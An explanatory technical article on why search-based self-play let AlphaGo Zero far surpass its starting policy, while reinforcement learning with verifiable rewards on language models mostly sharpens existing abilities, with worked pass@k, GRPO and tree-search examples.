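# Why Self-Play in Games Surpassed Its Starting Policy While Reinforcement Learning on Language Models Mostly Sharpens

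## What do surpassing and sharpening a starting policy mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions behind good scores more likely. In games, this has taken programs far beyond their starting ability. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero from random moves at the board game Go. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier AlphaGo program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

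Developers now train language models with the same family of methods. They reward a model when its answer to a mathematics or programming problem is correct (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR), and scores on such problems climb steeply. But *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that when models had hundreds of attempts at each problem, they solved more problems before this training than after it. The puzzle is why the method finds new ways to play Go but mostly makes language models better at what they could already do. Whether that is mostly what it does is disputed, partly because people use "surpass" to mean different things.

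### Policies and the update that changes them

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next step. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes in the current situation and assigns a probability to each possible next step. In Go, the situation is the board and the steps are the legal moves, of which a typical position has about 250. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the steps are tokens, which are words or word fragments. The model draws a token, adds it to the text and draws again until the answer is complete. One complete attempt, whether a game or an answer, is called a rollout.

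The starting policy is the network's behavior when reinforcement learning begins. A language model gets its starting policy from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing. The model that a reinforcement-learning run starts from is called the base model. AlphaGo got its starting policy in a similar way. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time.

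Reinforcement learning then changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, written θ. The basic recipe is the policy gradient:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction to change the parameters to make a more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the result was than expected. A positive A makes the action more likely, a negative A makes it less likely, and an A of zero changes nothing. AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning stage used this rule. Every move of a won game got +1 and every move of a lost game got −1. In a second pass, Silver and colleagues subtracted a prediction of the result, so winning from a position that was already likely to win gave an advantage close to zero.

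For language models a common way to compute A is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the answer receives that same number. Suppose the model writes eight answers and one is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the right answer gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If four of the eight are right, the values are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a lone success a much harder push than a success in a mixed group; the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always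 gets right. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question teaches nothing in that round. (The complete method also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it can subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of a reference model.)

The update is computed only from rollouts that the policy itself produced, but the policy uses the same parameters for every question and every board position, so making one solution more likely also changes the probability of texts that the model has never sampled. Without this effect, the policy gradient could never produce new behavior.

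### How two pass@k curves can cross

Language-model researchers measure success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made it a standard measure. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

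pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. In practice nobody knows p. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, so Chen and colleagues drew n samples, counted the c correct ones, and computed the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain at least one correct sample: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

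In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.05. The trained model solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model solves more than ten times as many problems as the base model. The curves cross at eighteen attempts, and by a hundred the base model has solved nearly every problem while the trained model has solved only six in ten. The bottom row measures coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a stated, large number of tries.

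Real crossings are smaller, such as the one *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Training raised its pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. This is weak evidence for the paper's unqualified conclusion that reinforcement learning sharpens and does not expand. The two pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 solved problems out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

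The same formula applies to training. A GRPO group of eight contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is the model's pass@8 on that question. This is about 34% for a question with p = 0.05 and about 4% for one with p = 0.005. In the other 96% of rounds, the second question contributes nothing.

### Better on average, or able to do more

A policy can surpass its starting point by scoring better on average, or by succeeding at tasks the starting policy would fail however often it tried. The trained model in the table scores far better on average, but it succeeds at no task that the starting policy would always fail.

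Sharpening means moving probability onto good outputs that the starting policy already produced. It raises pass@1 without widening coverage. Discovery means learning to produce successful outputs that the starting policy would not produce in any feasible number of tries. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses "sharpening" more narrowly, for any process that tilts a model towards the answers it is most confident in, with no outside check on whether they are right. In the wider sense, the signal can also come from a program that marks the answers.

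Lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, can sharpen the model a little without any training. Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for one of their smaller models when it had a single attempt, and 0.8 was best when it had a hundred, because concentrating on likely choices helps with one attempt but hurts with many. Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model much further. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that sixteen answers to a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, had 15.6 different openings on average when they came from a base model and 3.2 when they came from its GRPO-trained version. Having fewer openings could lead a model to solve fewer problems, but it doesn't have to.

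Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured the two kinds of improvement separately. Yang compared twenty released models with the models they started from, all of which write out long reasoning before they answer, and drew eight answers per problem from each. The paper splits each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing (answering before the allowance of tokens runs out), reliability (being right once finished) and reach. Reach is the credit the trained model gets for solving problems that the base finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the credit the base gets in the reverse case. It added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Where the allowance was tight, most of the change came from finishing, and the base closed most of that gap by itself when Yang gave it more tokens. So part of the "better average" can come from learning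 to finish within the allowance.

Reinforcement learning on language models can do more than sharpen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which it raised pass@128 above the base model's, but only when pretraining had barely covered the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

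### Wins and solved problems

Go programs do not have a pass@k. They have an Elo rating, which summarises results against other players. The rating gap between two players fixes the expected score:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

A lead of 230 Elo points means winning about 79% of games. The scale has an arbitrary zero and no maximum, since a player can always gain more by beating a stronger opponent, but scores on a fixed set of problems can't exceed 100%. On one popular set of 500 mathematics problems, the base model that Yue and colleagues tested already solved 96.2% at least once in 256 tries, so reinforcement learning could add less than four percentage points of coverage, whatever the model learned.

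Elo also doesn't distinguish sharpening from discovery. A Go network that played its favourite move more often and its bad moves less often would gain rating without discovering anything new. AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning stage shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. The network it produced beat the imitation-trained network it started from in more than 80% of games, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. The measure used for language models would instead be whether the starting network can beat its successor at least once in ten games. If it wins one game in five, the chance of that is 89%, so by this measure the starting network could already do the task.

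In a game, a large enough lead on average becomes a difference in reach, because the weaker player is unlikely to win even once in many attempts. Silver and colleagues rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the 2015 version of AlphaGo at 3,144. The Elo formula gives the older program about eight chances in a million of winning a single game, and less than a 1% chance of winning at least once in 1,024 games. The formula is less reliable for a gap this large, and both ratings include the look-ahead search that the programs run while playing. Ratings alone are not enough to identify what the stronger program has learned that the weaker one has not. The AlphaGo Zero paper therefore also examines the games, which contain corner sequences that professionals had not known.

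### What counts as out of reach

A starting policy's support, meaning everything to which it gives a probability above zero, is a poor measure of its limits because it rules nothing out. A Go player that picks uniformly among the legal moves gives some probability to every legal game, including games that would beat Lee Sedol, but it doesn't know how to beat him. With 250 choices at each of 150 moves, the probability of any particular game is 250^−150, or about 10^−360. Similarly, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that any sequence of tokens that leads to the right answer has a non-zero probability under any language model.

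A solution isn't new just because the base model would hardly ever write that exact text. A model that gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of two thirds gives the whole text a probability of about 10^−176, yet it may still solve the problem half the time, because a vast number of other texts are also correct. The test is whether p, the total probability of all successful outputs, is large enough for a success to turn up in a practical number of tries. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would produce a correct answer if k, the number of samples per problem, were astronomically large, so they base their argument on k between 128 and 1,024.

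Whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on the number of tries, so that number has to be stated. A problem with p = 0.3% goes unsolved in 1,024 attempts about one time in twenty, and so does a problem with p = 17% in sixteen attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a language-model agent got better results in two attempts than its base model got in sixteen, and offers this as evidence that training went beyond sharpening. That may be true, but the invented model in the table passes the same test without having discovered anything. Its pass@2 is 59.4%, compared with 56.0% for the base model's pass@16. If sixteen tries are all that anyone would run on a long agent task, as may be the case, the gain is real for the user. But the comparison doesn't show what the base model could do with a thousand tries.

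When k is large, a model can get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, because a correct answer reached by a bad argument should not count as a success.

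### Random starts and human starts

AlphaGo Zero is an awkward comparison for language models under the feasible-tries test. Its starting policy was random, so almost anything it learned was out of that policy's reach. Surpassing that policy was therefore much less remarkable than surpassing people. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, contrast it with the earlier versions, which first trained on thousands of human games.

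Those earlier versions are closer to a language model, and so is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. In all three cases, reinforcement learning starts from a policy that was trained to imitate people, so it already performs sensibly and has human habits. DeepMind (2019) first trained AlphaStar's network on recorded human games. With that training alone, it won 95% of its games against StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" AI, which plays at around the level of a gold-league human, a middling rank. After reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, the version in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

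## How did self-play in Go get past its starting policy?

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both learned from self-play, meaning games against current or earlier copies of themselves. AlphaGo used the plain policy gradient, much as language-model training does now, and gained a few hundred Elo points but lost some of the variety in its play. AlphaGo Zero ran a look-ahead search before every move of every training game and trained its network to imitate the search, which took it thousands of Elo points above its starting level.

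### Plain self-play made AlphaGo stronger and narrower

Silver and colleagues began AlphaGo's reinforcement learning with a copy of the network that had learned to predict human moves. The copy played about 1.3 million games in one day, in 10,000 batches of 128. The imitation stage had taken three weeks. In each batch the opponent was an earlier version of the network, picked at random so that the network would not learn to beat only its latest version. The trained network beat its starting network and won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations before each move and the network ran none. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

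The complete AlphaGo program also looks ahead. Its Monte Carlo tree search tries many continuations from the current position, using a policy network to suggest which moves to try. The network trained to imitate humans did this better than the stronger network produced by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans "select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. Speed can't explain the difference, because the two networks have the same structure. Speed does matter in search, though. One slower variant of the policy network won 69% of games against AlphaGo's usual one when both played without search, but only 5% when each guided a search with the same time limit. So reinforcement learning seems to have sharpened the network in Go too, improving its single best guess but making its list of candidate moves worse.

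*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) measured this narrowing in chess by taking a strong network that plays without search and training it further with self-play and a policy gradient. Without a constraint to keep its play varied, the network collapsed onto a single opening line. It became more likely to find short forced checkmates, but its probability of producing a complete mate in five fell to 7% of its original value. Versions with a penalty for dropping the original network's promising moves kept more of their range. Even so, the puzzles they newly solved were ones where the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. Training produced no new solutions where that move had started with a probability below about 0.05. These runs lasted only about two thousand steps and started from a network that was already very strong, so they don't show where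 a much longer run would end.

AlphaGo's stronger network was useful for generating games to train a value network, which estimates the expected result of a position for the player to move. Silver and colleagues trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the stronger network had played against itself. They used separate games because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result. When they trained on whole human games instead, the value network memorized the outcomes, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. With separate games, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the stronger network, and it took 15,000 times less computation. A value network trained on the stronger network's games also worked better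 inside AlphaGo than one trained on the imitation network's games.

AlphaGo therefore chose its moves with an imitation network, a value network and a search. The imitation network alone rated 1,517 Elo, and the full program on one machine rated 2,890. Looking ahead was worth almost 1,400 points, far more than the reinforcement-learning stage, yet the policy network never learned anything from it. AlphaGo could find a better move by searching, play it, and be no more likely to suggest it next time. (The version that beat Lee Sedol went part of the way, since its value network learned from games that the full program had played.)

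### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues used the results of the search as training data for the policy. Training repeats the following loop.

1. A single network takes in the board and returns two things. One is p, a probability for each possible move. The other is v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move.

2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For every move a from every position s in its search tree, it stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions that it has reached through that move. A simulation walks down the tree and at each position takes the move with the highest score:

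   Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second, weighted by c, favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program then adds the position to the tree and averages its value into Q for every move on the path.

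3. The program turns visits into search probabilities π, where π_a is proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a game, for variety, and close to 0 afterwards, so that the program plays the most visited move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a winner, z, which is +1 or −1 from each player's point of view.

4. Every position in the game becomes a training example with two targets, π and z. The network's parameters θ change so as to reduce the loss

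   l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards those found by the search, and the third discourages large parameters.

5. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and produces the next games, now with a better guide for its search.

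The second term of the loss is the main difference from AlphaGo. AlphaGo gave all of a player's moves the same credit or blame, depending on whether that player won. AlphaGo Zero's network got a separate target at every move, so a good move in a lost game could still become more likely.

### One search by hand

In an invented position with three legal moves, the network gives move A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. Every position the search reaches through A has a value of 0.1 for the player to move, every position through B has −0.1, and every position through C has 0.6. The constant c is 1, and Q starts at 0 for a move without visits. The table shows each move's score at each simulation and the move that the search then visits.

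| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited | Visits so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, goes to the likeliest) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.28 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.35 | A | 3, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | C | 3, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.82 | C | 3, 1, 2 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.76 | C | 3, 1, 3 |
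| 8 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.73 | C | 3, 1, 4 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.71 | C | 3, 1, 5 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.70 | C | 3, 1, 6 |

For the first four simulations, the search follows the network's preferences. By the fifth, the bonus for move C has grown large enough that the search tries it. C evaluates well, so the search keeps returning to it. With τ = 1, the search probabilities for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, compared with the network's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

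A player who follows the network's probabilities gets an average value of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.14, while one who follows the search's probabilities gets 0.38. In training, the policy term of the loss pushes each move's raw score (the number that the network converts into a probability) in proportion to π − p, which is +0.4 for C and −0.2 for each of A and B. Under AlphaGo's rule, the push would depend on which move the network played and who won the game. The network would play C in only one game in five, and if it played A and won, A would become more likely.

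A real search goes deeper and applies the same selection rule to the opponent's replies, so C's average would fall if the opponent had a strong answer to it.

### Why the search improves the policy, and when it might not

Policy iteration is a classic method that alternates two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement uses those estimates to build a better policy. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an approximate form of policy iteration, in which search serves as the improvement step and the results of games played with search serve as the evaluation step.

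They call the search a "policy improvement operator". *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an operator that takes in a policy and returns one whose expected result is at least as good from every position and better from at least one, unless the old policy was already optimal. One way to achieve this is to shift probability at each position towards moves with higher Q, the expected result of making that move and then following the old policy. The example did this when it raised the average from 0.14 to 0.38. Improvement is certain if the Q values are exact, but not if they are estimates.

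Search can also make the policy worse if the network's value estimates are wrong. Suppose that in the same example the network is wrong about C, whose true value is −0.6. The network's own probabilities are then worth −0.10 on average, and the search's are worth −0.34. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) makes sufficiently accurate value estimates a condition of the improvement. AlphaGo Zero corrects such errors by playing games. When the search overrates C, the program plays C in some games and loses, and the first term of the loss function then lowers the network's value estimates for such positions.

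*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that this kind of search is also not guaranteed to improve the policy when it runs few simulations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant with a provable improvement as unusual in its family. "Policy improvement operator" therefore describes what the search does in practice, given a decent value estimate and enough simulations. Silver and colleagues say only that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves than the network.

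The search also has to try a move before it can recommend it. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that visit counts approximate the best policy under a penalty for departing from the network's own probabilities, and that this penalty weakens as simulations increase. It also notes that some moves may need a very large number of simulations to get even one visit. In the example, if C had a probability of 0.002 and A had most of the rest, the search would need more than 3,000 simulations to visit C once. With 1,600, it would never visit C, and training would lower the network's probability for C even though it was the best move.

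AlphaGo Zero deals with this by adding noise. In training games, the program replaces the network's probabilities at the current position with a mixture of 75% network and 25% random noise, which puts most of its weight on a few moves. If the noise happened to give C a fifth of its weight, C's probability would rise from 0.002 to about 0.05, and the search would visit C within a few dozen simulations. If C were bad, the search would drop it again after a visit or two. A policy gradient has no comparable check on the policy's probabilities. As Miłosz and colleagues point out, once a move's probability reaches zero, the policy never tries it again, so no later reward can bring it back.

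### Search against the policy gradient from the same start

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo in many ways, so its success doesn't prove that learning from search was the cause. The cleanest test comes from Hex, a smaller game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed nearly the same loop, which they called Expert Iteration, and tested it on a 9×9 board. In this loop, a network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a search (the expert).

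They began with a tree search that used no neural network and ran 10,000 simulations per move, and trained two versions of a network to imitate it. One learned to predict the move the search chose, and the other learned the share of visits each move got. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger because visit shares also show which mistakes do little harm. After training on more data, the second network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, without doing any search itself.

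Anthony and colleagues then put the network inside the search. This combination won 97% of games against the original search, whereas doubling the original's simulations won 56%. The network had caught up with the original search, and adding it to the search put the search far ahead again. They note that the speed of this process depends on how far the search is ahead of the network and how much of that lead the network learns.

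For the main comparison, Anthony and colleagues continued training this same network in two ways, with the policy gradient method from AlphaGo and with Expert Iteration. Both used the same network design and no value network. They ran each method five times and measured computation by the number of network evaluations. The networks trained on search through Expert Iteration improved faster and became stronger, and they improved at every iteration with little variation between runs. They attribute this to search considering several replies to each move, which keeps its plans from overfitting to one opponent.

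This is good evidence that the search matters, because the starting policy and the network were the same. But the experiment was small. It used a 9×9 board, and Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times more computation. The policy gradient might have closed the gap in a much longer run.

### What AlphaGo Zero's results compare

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It won their match 100–0 using one machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. That score reflects both the new training method and a better network. Silver and colleagues tested the network designs separately, on a fixed set of games. A more modern type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added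 about another 600.

A second comparison avoids that problem. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, and used it in the same kind of search. It played better at first, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (Silver and colleagues write the reverse in their main text, but these are the errors they list.) Beyond a certain level, then, playing stronger Go is a different goal from imitating people more closely.

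AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm, network design and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from a network trained on human games and kept some hand-built inputs. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games and had a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero, after a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games with a larger network, was rated 327 points higher and beat Master 89–11. Starting from human games may have made Master weaker, although the hand-built inputs could equally be responsible. The human start clearly did not limit Master to human level, which matters for language models because they also start from imitation.

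Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed much of what was special to Go. Their program, AlphaZero, dropped the 400-game test, updated one network continuously, used 800 simulations per move, and no longer exploited the symmetry of the Go board. Starting from random play, it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two hours. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40 at Go. The same method worked for all three games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

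All of these programs had the exact rules, so the search could work out the position after any sequence of moves and score any finished game without error. At the start of training, when the network's probabilities and values were noise, those scores were the only real information in the system.

### What was new in its play

Silver and colleagues tracked which joseki, the standard corner sequences, AlphaGo Zero played throughout its training. After ten hours, it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it preferred the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals. Later it came to prefer a variation of it that professionals had not known. It also learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn, much later in training. In chess, AlphaZero independently discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings and played them frequently during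 training.

The random starting policy could produce almost no good play, so the new joseki (corner sequences) matter mainly as a comparison with human players. The difference from human play is real but limited. AlphaGo Zero's strongest network still matched the professional's move 51.3% of the time, so its play was mostly recognisable to experts, with better choices at some points. Silver and Hassabis write of "unconventional strategies and creative new moves", and the new joseki are the most specific evidence of these.

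The human-trained network might have found the new variations if someone had sampled enough moves from it. Its accuracy at predicting professionals' moves doesn't settle this, because a network can put a small probability on a move that no professional plays.

### Strength with and without search

Much of the final strength comes from searching during the game. Without look-ahead, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. Other systems show similar gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, at the level of a weak professional without search and, with 512 simulations per move, well above any human. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured a chess engine built on a small budget. The rating scales differ, so only the gap within each row is meaningful.

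| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3,055 | 5,185 (5 seconds per move) | 2,130 |
| KataGo | about 2,738 | about 4,500 (512 simulations) | about 1,762 |
| Low-budget chess engine | 1,658 | 3,251 (100,000 simulations) | 1,593 |

More search keeps helping, but by less each time. In the chess engine, the last tenfold increase in simulations added only 137 points.

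So a comparison between AlphaGo Zero and a language model that writes out an answer should use the network-alone rating, which also rose far above the level of imitation. Without search, AlphaGo's human-imitating network rated 1,517, on a scale that Silver and colleagues tied to the same older programs, and AlphaGo Zero's network rated about 1,540 points higher. By the Elo formula, the imitation network would win about one game in 7,000 against it. Some of that lead comes from AlphaGo Zero's network being much deeper. Even so, that network without search rated only 89 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which searched using 176 GPUs.

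## What happens to the range of problems a language model can solve?

Search-based training took Go networks to a level that their starting networks would almost never reach, however many games they played. For language models, the closest comparable test is coverage. In most published tests, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 a lot while coverage stayed level or fell slightly. There are exceptions, and the size of any drop depends on the problems, the length of training and how researchers measure coverage.

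### What Yue and colleagues tested

Yue and colleagues mostly took models that other groups had already trained with RLVR and compared each one with the model it started from.

| Task | Starting models | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
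| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics sets range from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Yue and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem on the larger sets and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples to help the base model.

In the mathematics comparisons, the trained model led at small k, but the base model overtook it when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24 but fell behind them as k grew. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

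Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For programming, they report results for about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one.

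### Coverage during one training run

To watch coverage change, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Each batch had 128 problems, with eight answers per problem. They tested the model on the training problems, on 821 held-out problems from the same collection, and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
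|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Coverage fell only slightly, by about 58 of the 2,000 training problems, 43 of the 821 held-out problems and 4 of the 500 problems in MATH500. On the two Omni-MATH sets it fell at every check, so chance is an unlikely explanation there. Coverage of MATH500 was nearly flat, and it had little room to rise. In the training set, though, about a third of the problems were unsolved at the start, and 450 steps of training on those problems brought no net gain.

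Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, where coverage fell fastest. By then the model was probably learning the 2,000 training problems in particular, since it had practised on each about 29 times. A longer run on many more problems might behave differently.

The run was also unlikely to find solutions that the base model could not. In 450 steps, the model made about 230 attempts at each training problem, fewer than the 256 that the base model got in the test. If the base model fails a problem 256 times, training will usually produce no successes on it either. The model could then learn to solve that problem only through practice on other problems.

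### Whether the base model's rare successes were real

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems, those a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound solutions for 23.

Removing the AIME24 problems whose answers the base model could sometimes guess without any working left 18. The base model solved seven hard problems, and its reasoning was sound on five of the six that could be judged. The trained model's reasoning was sound on four of six. These samples are small, but they show that lucky guesses don't account for most of the base model's rare successes.

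Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | everything before it))

T is the number of tokens, and a lower result means more predictable text. They drew 16 answers from each model for two AIME24 problems. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most predictable answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model's distribution.

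Perplexity is too coarse to support that conclusion because it averages over every token. Suppose the base model gives each token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9. The answer's perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead had a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would rise only to 1.16, but the base model would produce all ten about once in 10^20 attempts. The lists of solved problems are better evidence than perplexity.

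### Changing the algorithm or the temperature

To check whether the result was due to one training method, Yue and colleagues compared six policy-gradient methods (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO), which differ mainly in how they compute the advantage and limit each update. Pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 10.2 to between 23.8 and 28.1, while pass@256 ended between 67.0 and 69.7, compared with 69.1 for the base model.

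So three of the six finished level with the base model or just above it, and on MATH500 all six finished slightly above it. The conclusion that coverage grew little fits these figures better than the paper's broader claim that base models consistently outperform RL-trained models at large k.

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's output less varied, which could reduce coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost randomness explains only part of the gap. Training with 32 sampled answers per problem instead of eight also helped a little, while adding a KL penalty made pass@128 much worse.

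In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Yue and colleagues state the conclusion more narrowly, writing that current RLVR in the open-source community may not yet deliver an "AlphaGo moment". They also report that a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a much stronger model trained purely with RLVR, showed the same pattern.

### Imitating a stronger model did widen coverage

In distillation, a model learns to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and a version trained with RLVR. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k. A model with seven billion parameters was therefore large enough to gain abilities that the base model lacked and that RLVR did not produce.

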